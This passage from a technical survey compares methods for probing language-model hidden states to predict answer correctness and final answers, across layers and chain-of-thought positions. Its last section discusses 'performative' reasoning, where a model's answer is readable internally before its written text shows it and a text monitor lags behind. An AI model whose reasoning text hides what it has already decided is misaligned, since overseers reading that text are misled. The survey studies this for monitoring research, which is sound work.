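The estimate $t_i$ can be a better training target than the label. A lucky guess has the label 1, for example, but the later probe might give it 0.6. Distillation, as this method is called, improved the average AUROC in all three subjects:

| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
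| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closed 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averaged the percentages of the individual models. Either way, part of the advantage of reading after the answer came from better training targets, not from information that exists only after the answer.

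The gain from distillation depends on the type of predictor. In a smaller test, distillation with ridge regression lowered the calibration error on factual questions from 0.156 to 0.121, but with logistic regression the error rose to 0.183. Kale also reports that distillation beats an ordinary early probe with as few as 25 training examples, but the later probe that supplies the targets was trained on the full set of labelled answers, so the method needs far more than 25 labels in total. The distilled predictors worked on new datasets within a subject but gave no consistent benefit across subjects.

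## How the best probe layer changes with the task

The best layer for a correctness probe often differs between datasets, but this is weak evidence that harder tasks need probes at deeper layers, because the datasets also differ in subject, prompt and answer format. In a comparison that kept the format more uniform, the best layer differed by at most two layers between datasets. Several results also suggest that the exact layer matters less than the penalty on the probe's weights and the token it reads.

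### A weaker signal or a later peak

Difficulty could change a layer sweep in two ways. Errors on hard questions might be harder to detect at every layer, which would lower the whole AUROC curve but leave its peak in place. Alternatively, the signal might be just as strong but form later, which would move the peak. Here are invented AUROCs for both cases:

| Questions | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 | Depth 1 |
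|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hard, with a weaker signal | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Hard, with a later peak | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

A probe fixed at half depth does worse on hard questions whether the signal peaks at a deeper layer or is simply weaker. Moving the probe to a depth of 0.75 restores the AUROC to 0.80 in the first case but doesn't help in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires a sweep over many layers.

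A sweep can also show a weaker signal for reasons unrelated to how recognisable the errors are. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a probe detects only difficulty. Its AUROC is 0.90 on an equal mix of the two, but 0.5 at every layer on the hard questions alone, because difficulty no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Benchmark difficulty labels may also be a poor measure of difficulty for the model. HotpotQA's labels, for example, were only weakly related to a small model's uncertainty, so a layer sweep that groups questions by those labels could show no change in the best layer even if difficulty for the model does affect it.

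### Three datasets, three depths

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* compared probes across the layers of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, GSM8K and the medical exam questions in MedQA. The table gives the median best layer over the three models, as a relative depth and as a distance from the last layer.

| Dataset | What the prompt asks for | Before the answer | After the answer |
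|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | a brief answer | 0.58 (15 layers from the end) | 0.68 (15) |
| GSM8K | a worked solution | 0.69 (11) | 0.69 (9) |
| MedQA | only the letter of an option | 0.83 (9) | 0.89 (3) |

In the 36-layer model, depths of 0.58 and 0.83 correspond to layers 21 and 30, a large difference. The paper recommends counting from the last layer because that distance is more stable than relative depth. This is true across model sizes. Before the answer, the median best layer was 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in the three models, while its relative depth ranged from 0.68 to 0.83. But the distance was not more stable across datasets, where it ranged from 15 layers to 9 before the answer and from 15 to 3 after it, so someone with a new task would still not know which layer to probe.

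These medians are also fragile because each comes from only three models. On MedQA, the smallest model's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.514 after the answer, barely above chance, so the choice of its "best" layer there is mostly luck. *PEP* chose layers on 1,000 validation questions. With that many questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the difference in AUROC between many neighbouring layers.

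The later peaks don't line up with weaker signals either. These are the linear probe's AUROCs after the answer:

| Dataset | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| GSM8K | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| MedQA | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.737 |

MedQA has the latest median peak layer, but in the largest model its signal is stronger than GSM8K's. If difficulty both weakened the signal and moved its peak to later layers, the task with the latest peak should also have the weakest signal.

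### When the format stays the same

The prompts in that study may explain part of the shift in the best layer. On MedQA, the model has to work out an answer and then convert it into a single letter, and earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that this conversion happens fairly late in the network. GSM8K doesn't require this step because the model writes out a solution. The best layer could therefore differ between the two datasets even if their questions were equally hard.

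Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used a more uniform set-up. They gave models ready-made texts, some factual and some not, and always read the last token. The texts came from TruthfulQA and from two collections of dialogue, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The best layers were:

| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
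| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best layer depended more on the model than on the dataset. The comparison shows that the best layer can stay almost the same when the task changes, but none of these datasets involves maths, so a task that requires calculation could still shift it more.

The probe's direction changed with the dataset. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues computed the difference between the average states of factual and false texts, then measured the cosine similarity between these directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The similarity averaged 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. A probe moved from TruthfulQA to FaithDial would therefore be at nearly the right layer, but its direction would be nearly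 perpendicular to the right one, and changing the layer would not fix that.

Labelled examples from the new dataset help only partly. With 500 of them, Mistral-7B's probes reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

Subject matter can also shift a detector's scores without changing how well they separate right from wrong. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats tested detectors based on the geometry of hidden states and found that many are sensitive to the subject, such as maths or history. Suppose a right and a wrong maths answer score 6 and 5, and a right and a wrong history answer score 2 and 1. The ranking is perfect within each subject, but the AUROC over both together is 0.75 because the wrong maths answer outscores the right history answer. A simple normalisation raised AUROC by 34 points in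 Yeats's tests with several subjects. Without such a correction, the signal in a mixed dataset can seem weak at every layer even when it is strong within each subject.

### Easy and hard science questions

Comparing easy and hard questions within one format comes closer to isolating difficulty. The ARC science questions are split into an Easy set and a Challenge set, which contains only questions that two simple text-matching programs got wrong. The Challenge set is also harder for language models. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B got 84.3% of the Easy questions right and 65.3% of the Challenge questions.

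Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, trained probes on both sets and on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The probes read the last token of a candidate answer and had to tell whether it was right. The sweep covered only the second half of the network:

| Training set | Best layer of 32 | Accuracy there | At layer 17 | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
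| ARC-Easy | 20 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18 | 71.9% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 18 | 69.2% | 67.1% | 62.0% |

The layer sweep can't establish whether difficulty delays the signal. The harder ARC set has the earlier peak, the opposite of what a delay would produce, but the sweep seems to measure how well each layer's probe works on average across nine datasets, eight of which it was not trained on, rather than where the signal peaks for easy or hard questions. The paper describes the numbers as accuracy per dataset, but at layer 17 they match, to the last digit, each probe's average over the nine test datasets in the main results.

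The curves are also noisy. For ARC-Easy, accuracy is 71.1% at layer 19, 73.8% at layer 20 and 68.2% at layer 21. Jumps of this size between adjacent layers probably come from probe training, so a two-layer difference between the peaks of two such curves is only weak evidence that the best layer differs.

The main results are more informative about the strength of the signal. At the middle layer, a probe trained on ARC-Challenge was right on 80.1% of ARC-Easy questions and 75.3% of ARC-Challenge questions. A probe trained on ARC-Easy was right on 84.0% of the easy questions and 75.6% of the hard ones. Both probes did worse on the hard questions, including the one trained on them. The probe trained on easy questions did as well on hard questions as the probe trained on hard ones, although it had about twice as many training questions. This suggests that easy and hard questions of the same kind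 share a direction, at least at that layer, unlike questions from unrelated datasets.

A better test would group the questions in a single dataset by how often the model solves them over repeated attempts. Within each group, researchers would probe every layer using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then repeat this on different samples to see how far the peak layer moves by chance. The repeats are essential because noise alone could explain the differences between the peaks above.

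### Stronger models, stronger or weaker signals

The difficulty of a fixed set of questions also depends on the model, but the results on model size conflict. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models and found that detection generally improved with size. On TruthfulQA, the best layer's AUROC rose from 0.912 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.969 in Qwen2.5-32B. In *PEP*, by contrast, the linear probe's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.821 in the smallest model to 0.704 in the largest.

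The first study labels the same texts for every model, so a larger model, which knows more, is more likely to represent which ones are false. The second labels each model's own answers. A small model's wrong solutions may contain obvious mistakes, while a large model's mistakes are mainly ones it can't recognise.

Large models also make fewer errors to study, so the second trend is less certain. On GSM8K, the 95% interval for the gain from the paper's own method over the linear probe ran from 0.012 to 0.146 in the largest model. On TriviaQA, which had many more test questions, the interval was narrower, from 0.106 to 0.121.

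The labelling also matters for layer choice, because a probe that works on ready-made texts may not work on a model's own answers. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the best probe on ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943. That probe's direction had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model generated itself, which is no better than guessing. The layers that worked best on the ready-made answers may therefore not be the best ones for a model's own answers.

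### The cost of a fixed guess

Someone who can't run a sweep has to guess a layer. Lee and colleagues measured what different guesses cost, averaged over three models and three datasets:

| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Best for each model and dataset | 0.952 |

The middle layer is a good default, since a probe there scores only 0.011 lower than one at the best layer. The choice of layer matters more on TruthfulQA, where a probe scores 0.855 a quarter of the way through the model and 0.940 at the best layer.

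Sweeping all the layers takes little compute when the probes are linear. One pass through the model gives the states of every layer, and Lee and colleagues could then score all the layers on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds. An automatic method for choosing a layer therefore needs some advantage over a sweep, such as needing no labels or training fewer probes.

### Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension

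One method chooses the layer without using labels. It relies on the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but if all the states lay along a curved line, their intrinsic dimension would be 1.

A common estimator uses the distances from each state $i$ to its nearest neighbour ($r_{i,1}$) and its second-nearest neighbour ($r_{i,2}$):

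$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest. If the log of the ratio between these two distances averages 0.1, the estimate is 10 dimensions, and if it averages 0.05, the estimate is 20.

The rule takes the first effective peak of this quantity:

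1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the state at a chosen token after every layer.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at each layer.
3. Going up from the first layer, stop at the first peak that none of the next $w$ layers exceeds.
4. Train a probe with labelled answers at that layer only.

Suppose the dimensions at eight layers are 8, 12, 11, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 16, and $w$ is 3. The rule skips the peak at layer 2 because layer 4, which is within three layers, has a higher value. It selects layer 4 because layers 5 to 7 are all lower. Layer 8 is higher still, but it falls outside the three-layer window. Ignoring later peaks matters in practice because the highest dimension often occurs in very late layers, where correctness is harder to read. The rule is based on the idea that the first lasting peak marks the layer at which the model has built up abstract features of the text.

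In tests on five question-answering datasets with $w = 7$, small neural probes at the chosen layers had an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 at the layers with the highest dimension. On all five datasets, a linear probe at the chosen layer of the base Llama-3.1-8B model came within about 0.002 of the best result among the three layers on either side.

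The rule had only a small advantage over using the labels to choose a layer. Training a probe at every layer and picking the one with the lowest validation loss gave 0.725 and 0.846. On two summarisation datasets the rule's advantage was clearer, at 0.017 for Llama and 0.060 for Mistral. Since the probe needs labelled answers anyway, the rule mainly saves time. It takes about 10 seconds for the Llama model, compared with 30 to train probes at all layers.

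Changing which token the probes read affected the results for Llama much more than for Mistral. The probes above read the last token the model generated. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, and sometimes repeated or contradicted itself. Reading the last token of the first sentence instead raised its average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, and its average rose only from 0.853 to 0.869.

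### Bayesian search

Training some probes at every layer takes too much compute. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained neural probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations token by token, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose which layers to try.

The method starts with three random layers. It trains a probe at each and measures how many hallucinated tokens the probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the others. (The full objective also subtracts a penalty for disturbing the model's ability to predict text.) It then fits a smooth curve through the results, with a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the layers already tried. The next layer is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $U_{\text{best}}$:

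$$\text{EI}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U(\ell) - U_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Suppose the best score so far is 0.81. The curve predicts 0.80 ± 0.01 for a layer next to one already tried and 0.79 ± 0.05 for a layer far from all those tried. If the margins are standard deviations of a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.0008 for the near layer and 0.0115 for the far one, so the search tries the far layer despite its lower predicted score. Liang and Wang stop after five such steps, so they train at most eight probes instead of about 30.

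The search selected layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so layer 29 may be the last one in a count that includes the embeddings. The paper doesn't report how much the search improved on its default position at 95% of depth. Its results table also lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy, which is almost certainly a mistake. Another weakness is that the search relies on a smooth curve. If scores jump between neighbouring layers, as they did for ARC-Easy, a search with eight measurements can easily miss the best layer or select one that scored well by chance.

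### Averaging neighbouring layers

A detector can combine several layers instead of choosing one. Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, trains a separate linear probe at each of the five best, and averages the probes' probabilities. The five layers are usually consecutive, such as layers 17 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.

LayerMix beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC. Its average was 0.954, compared with 0.952. This is about what one would expect, because probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. If each of $K$ probes has noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

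$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

Averaging five probes would reduce the typical error from noise by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only 4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Probes on layers far apart make more varied mistakes, but many of them perform worse individually, and averaging over all layers gave only 0.944.

LayerMix is useful mainly because nobody has to know the best layer in advance. It scored 0.013 higher than the middle layer, which Lee and colleagues estimate corresponds to 15% to 20% fewer false alarms for a detector that catches 90% of the false texts.

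### Comparing layers with each other

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, discard the states themselves and keep only how much they differ between layers. They turn the numbers in each layer's state into a distribution with a softmax and compute the KL divergence between every pair of layers:

$$S_{ij} = D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(h_i/\tau)$$

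The temperature $\tau$ controls how peaked the distributions are. This softmax runs over the 4,096 components of the state, whereas a logit lens uses a softmax over the vocabulary, so $p_i$ is not a prediction of the next token. For a 32-layer model, the result is a grid of 1,024 numbers, which a set of decision trees uses to predict whether the answer is right.

Badash and colleagues compared this grid with ordinary probing in three models. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each method finds errors without flagging right answers. The grid did worse by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but better by 1.0 to 2.9 points when they came from different datasets. Discarding most of the state removes useful details, but apparently also details that apply to only one dataset.

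The grid also gave better probabilities on new datasets, as measured by the Brier score, defined here as one minus the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. In Llama-3.1-8B, it improved the score by 21 points out of 100. Always predicting 50% would score 75, so the ordinary probe did worse than that unless the grid scored at least 96. Part of the gain therefore reflects the ordinary probe's overconfidence on unfamiliar data, which recalibration might also reduce.

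### Following the whole trajectory

Damirchi and colleagues use the update that each layer makes to the state at every token of a question and candidate answer. A text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model therefore gives a sequence of 1,600 vectors. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, is given these vectors in order and predicts whether the answer is right.

They trained this classifier on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe at the middle layer, depending on the training set. To find out where the gain came from, they removed parts of the input or the order of the steps:

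| What the classifier uses | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: last token, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| All tokens, middle layer | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All tokens, all layers, without their order | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| All tokens, all layers, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |

When the classifier is trained on ARC-Easy, reading all layers at the last token accounts for almost the whole gain. When it is trained on ARC-Challenge, this accounts for about a third of the gain, and the rest appears only when the classifier reads all tokens at all layers. Reading more tokens at a single layer didn't help with either training set.

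The paper attributes the good transfer to using updates instead of states, which carry more information about the particular words. The results only partly support this. Compared with the LSTM that read updates, one that read states transferred better when trained on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well when trained on ARC-Easy (76.6%), and clearly worse only when trained on OpenBookQA (69.9% compared with 76.8%).

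### Why the gains differ so much

*DRIFT* (2026), a detector that reads middle layers, reports gains of up to 13 AUROC points over earlier methods. That is more than ten times the largest gain from LayerMix. The following table sets the claims side by side:

| Method | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five probes (Lee and colleagues) | the best single layer | +0.04 to +0.86 AUROC points |
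| Differences between layers (Badash and colleagues) | a linear probe, on other datasets | +1.0 to +2.9 precision–recall points |
| Whole trajectory (Damirchi and colleagues) | the middle layer, on other datasets | +0.8 to +11.7 points of accuracy |
| *DRIFT* | earlier detectors | up to +13 AUROC points |

Much of the spread in these gains comes from what each method was compared with. LayerMix was compared with the best layer on data like its training data, where a linear probe already scored 0.952, which left little room for improvement. The figure for *DRIFT* is its largest gain across 12 settings, and several of the earlier methods it was compared with use only the last layer.

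A poor choice of layer explains little of the trajectory classifier's gain over the linear probe. In the sweep by Damirchi and colleagues, using the best layer instead of the middle one would have raised the probe's average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points. With the same training sets, the trajectory classifier's average accuracy was 5.3 to 11.3 points higher than the middle-layer probe's. However, one test dataset, BoolQ, has a large influence on these averages. The classifier was right on 96.9% of BoolQ's yes/no questions when trained on ARC-Challenge, but on only 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. It is hard to see why training on science questions would work better, and without this result the classifier's average gain when trained on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

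The penalty on large probe weights can matter more than the choice of layer. Lee and colleagues found that a much heavier penalty than the usual software default raised the best layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 in models trained to follow instructions. This gain is twice the average difference between the middle layer and the best one. The linear probes in *PEP* used the default penalty. The paper's own method inserts a few trained vectors into the input to make the model's states more readable. On TriviaQA, it beat the linear probes by 0.027, 0.094 and 0.113 in the small, medium and large models, respectively. Larger models have longer state vectors, which make it easier for a lightly penalised probe to overfit, so overfitting in the linear probes may explain some of the method's growing advantage.

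Reading more layers can even make a detector worse. When Lee and colleagues joined the states of three layers, a linear probe on the combined vector had an AUROC of 0.870, while a probe on just the middle layer of the model, one of those three, had 0.941. The combined vector contains everything in the middle layer, so the loss must come from fitting the probe, not from missing information. CLAP, an existing method that learns how to weight the layers, scored 0.928 in the same tests. Lee and colleagues note that CLAP was designed for answers that a model generates itself, and that their results on ready-made texts don't contradict its published ones.

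## Reading answers and correctness during a chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a signal can be located by its position in the text as well as by its layer. In the studies so far, answers to harder questions mostly become readable later in the text, but in much the same layers. It is much harder to read whether the answer will be right, because many probes that seem to predict this early on mainly detect how difficult the question is.

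### Three ways to predict the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 61 layers, and GPT-OSS-120B through their reasoning. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each chain of thought, three methods tried to predict which option the model would finally choose:

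- An attention probe read one layer's hidden states for all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model pick a letter at once.
- A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

In its simplest form, an attention probe gives each token $t$ a weight and then classifies the weighted average of the states:

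$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Training fits the vector $q$, which gives useful tokens more weight, and the matrix $W$, which turns the weighted average into a score for each option. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 3, 0 and 0 for three tokens, their weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the average comes almost entirely from the first token.

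Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on MMLU, using prefixes of different lengths from each chain of thought. R1's best probe, at layer 32, predicted the model's final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in held-out reasoning. A linear probe at the same layer, which read only the latest token, reached 31.85%, compared with about 28% for chance. So the answer is readable from layer 32's states taken together, but a linear probe can't read it from most single tokens' states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports something similar in smaller models. When single late-layer states from a chain of thought were copied into a run in which the model answered directly, only 17% of them recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

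An attention probe is more powerful than a linear one, so it might work out the answer itself. To test this, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24% on held-out questions. That result doesn't rule out the possibility, because no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for new questions. The check would be informative on the training questions, where a powerful probe could memorise the labels. Forced answering is better evidence that the model itself has the answer early, because it involves no probe, and on MMLU it was also accurate from the start of the reasoning.

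### The same layers, further along in the text

In R1, the probes began to work at about layer 20 (relative depth 0.33) and continued to work up to about layer 60. This range was the same on both sets of questions, but the position in the text differed. On MMLU, the probes beat chance even before the question had ended. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model reasoned. GPT-OSS showed the same contrast, with readable answers in roughly the last two thirds of its 36 layers. (The paper's main text puts the range in R1's second half, which doesn't match its own layer-by-position maps.)

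The paper names three different layers for R1, which could suggest that harder questions need a deeper probe:

| Layer | Relative depth | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.52 | the most accurate probe on MMLU |
| 39 | 0.64 | the MMLU-trained probe that was most accurate on GPQA-Diamond (67.77%) |
| 52 | 0.85 | the probe shown in two plots for GPQA-Diamond, one of which calls it the best |

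The difference between layers 32 and 39 is weak evidence for such a shift. All the probes were trained on MMLU, so layer 39 is where they transfer best to GPQA, which may not be where GPQA answers are easiest to read. With 157 test questions, the best layer could also change by chance. GPT-OSS shows no such shift, with its best probes at layer 17 on MMLU and layer 16 on GPQA-Diamond. The paper doesn't explain why the plots use layer 52, and the layer numbers in some captions don't match those in the plots' titles.

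Boppana and colleagues tried adapting the probes with 19 GPQA questions, but the best accuracy only changed from 67.77% to 67.78%. They conclude that direct transfer is good enough. However, their learning rate was so low that probes trained from scratch on MMLU at that rate stayed at chance after 20 passes through the data. A few updates at that rate would barely change a probe, so the study doesn't really test probes trained on the harder questions. If GPQA answers were easiest to read along a different direction in deeper layers, these results might not show it.

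Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied more tasks, 12 in all, and also found that the position depends strongly on the task. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict the final answer from the hidden state at a single token. The best layers lay between the middle and the end of the network. For most of the analysis they used layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained on the tasks, both at a relative depth of 0.75.

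One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, then exceeded 90% once the model had counted the last digit. Until then the model hadn't worked out the answer, so no layer could have contained it. On simpler tasks, the first few tokens of the reasoning already roughly indicated the answer. Because most of the analysis used one layer for all tasks, it doesn't show whether each task has its own best layer.

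### How far the text lags behind

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's answer is already readable but the text continues as if the question were open. They measure this by plotting each method's accuracy against the position in the text and comparing the slopes of the curves for the probe and the text monitor:

$$\text{performativity rate} = \text{average of } |\text{slope}_{\text{probe}} - \text{slope}_{\text{monitor}}|$$

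| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

If the probe's accuracy stays at 90% while the monitor's rises steadily from 20% to 90%, the rate is 0.7. If the probe's rises from 60% to 90% and the monitor's from 30% to 60%, the rate is zero, even though the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means the two methods improved at nearly the same pace. It doesn't mean the text revealed everything the probe could read, and the probe was still somewhat ahead.

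The rate also depends on the monitor's instructions. Gemini was not allowed to use its own knowledge of the subject to predict a model's answer. A monitor allowed to do so would probably close much of the gap on MMLU. The models are usually right there, so knowing the correct answer is often enough to predict theirs.

MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in subject as well as difficulty, so comparing models of different sizes on the same questions helps separate the two. Boppana and colleagues gave the same MMLU questions to four smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over positions, was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer became readable mostly in the second half of its reasoning. This supports the idea that the answer becomes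 readable later in the text when the question is harder for the model. The layers are harder to compare because most of the 14-billion-parameter model's probes failed, possibly due to unstable training.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

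$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model often settled on its answer within a single sentence. Across four sets of maths, logic and science questions, this happened after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B.

The two studies may disagree because they kept different questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Such questions probably produced most of the very early answers on MMLU. Without them, the range of difficulty is narrower, and differences between models are easier to see.

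Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But in their own test on AIME 2025, errors in this text sometimes changed the answer, though less often than errors in the earlier text. When they randomly changed half of the numbers after the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B gave a different answer in 28% of runs. When they changed half of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, 73% of the answers changed.

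The text also carries some information about uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's answer was at least 90% throughout. In these traces, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the two rates differ only by a factor of about two. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between when these events occur and when the probe's prediction shifts.

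### Ending the reasoning early

If a probe already gives the final answer, the system can stop reasoning and output it, which saves tokens rather than layers. In R1, stopping at a probe confidence of 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, without stating the thresholds.

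These savings depend on a given level of confidence corresponding to the same accuracy on new questions. R1's probe, trained only on MMLU, was well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS's probe was more overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a threshold chosen on MMLU would stop the model's reasoning too soon there.

Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to recognise whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. The probe works on questions without fixed options. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first sign of a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such signs in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

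### The final answer or the next word

A probe that seems to predict the final answer may instead detect which option the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities using synthetic puzzles in which a model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. They selected correct solutions that named a wrong candidate first. At the token just before that name, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. The table gives the accuracies, with chance accuracy in brackets.

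| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

For Qwen, the first probe was 0.73 above chance and the second only 0.04. The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 0.182 sixteen tokens before the mention to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

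These results come from Qwen's last layer, which predicts the next token, so the final answer might have been readable in a middle layer instead. Han and colleagues checked four other layers. At layer 16 of 32, neither target was readable. The probe for the next mention reached 0.906 at layer 20 and 0.966 by layer 28, while the probe for the final answer stayed between 0.196 and 0.212. Reading a different layer would not have revealed the final answer at these tokens.

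They also added a vector for the right candidate to the states to test whether their probe could detect such an answer. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised the final-answer probe's accuracy to 0.317. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that form, although the model might represent its answer in another way.

The simplest explanation is that the model hadn't solved the puzzles yet, since they require several steps and a probe at the end of the prompt also scored at chance. The same probes might find a final answer on an easy recall question, so this experiment alone doesn't explain away the early answers on MMLU.

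Han and colleagues therefore tried lettered multiple-choice questions, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning. A quarter of the way through the chain of thought, their probe predicted the final letter with an accuracy of only 0.294, compared with 0.267 for always guessing the most common letter. Just before the model named an option other than its final answer, the probes again predicted that option (0.794) much better than the final one (0.303). But a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.426 instead of the expected one-third, probably because models often discuss the options in order, so Han and colleagues don't count this result as evidence.

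The probe probably failed to find early answers because it used only the latest 64 tokens. Boppana and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with a probe that used every token so far, and its accuracy averaged 64% over all positions. They also describe its accuracy as flat until late in the reasoning, and a curve that stayed flat near 29% could not produce an average that high.

A third experiment used Qwen3-8B and an attention probe over all the tokens so far, and its result was the reverse of the first. Han and colleagues looked at every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The table shows how far each probe was above its baseline, in percentage points:

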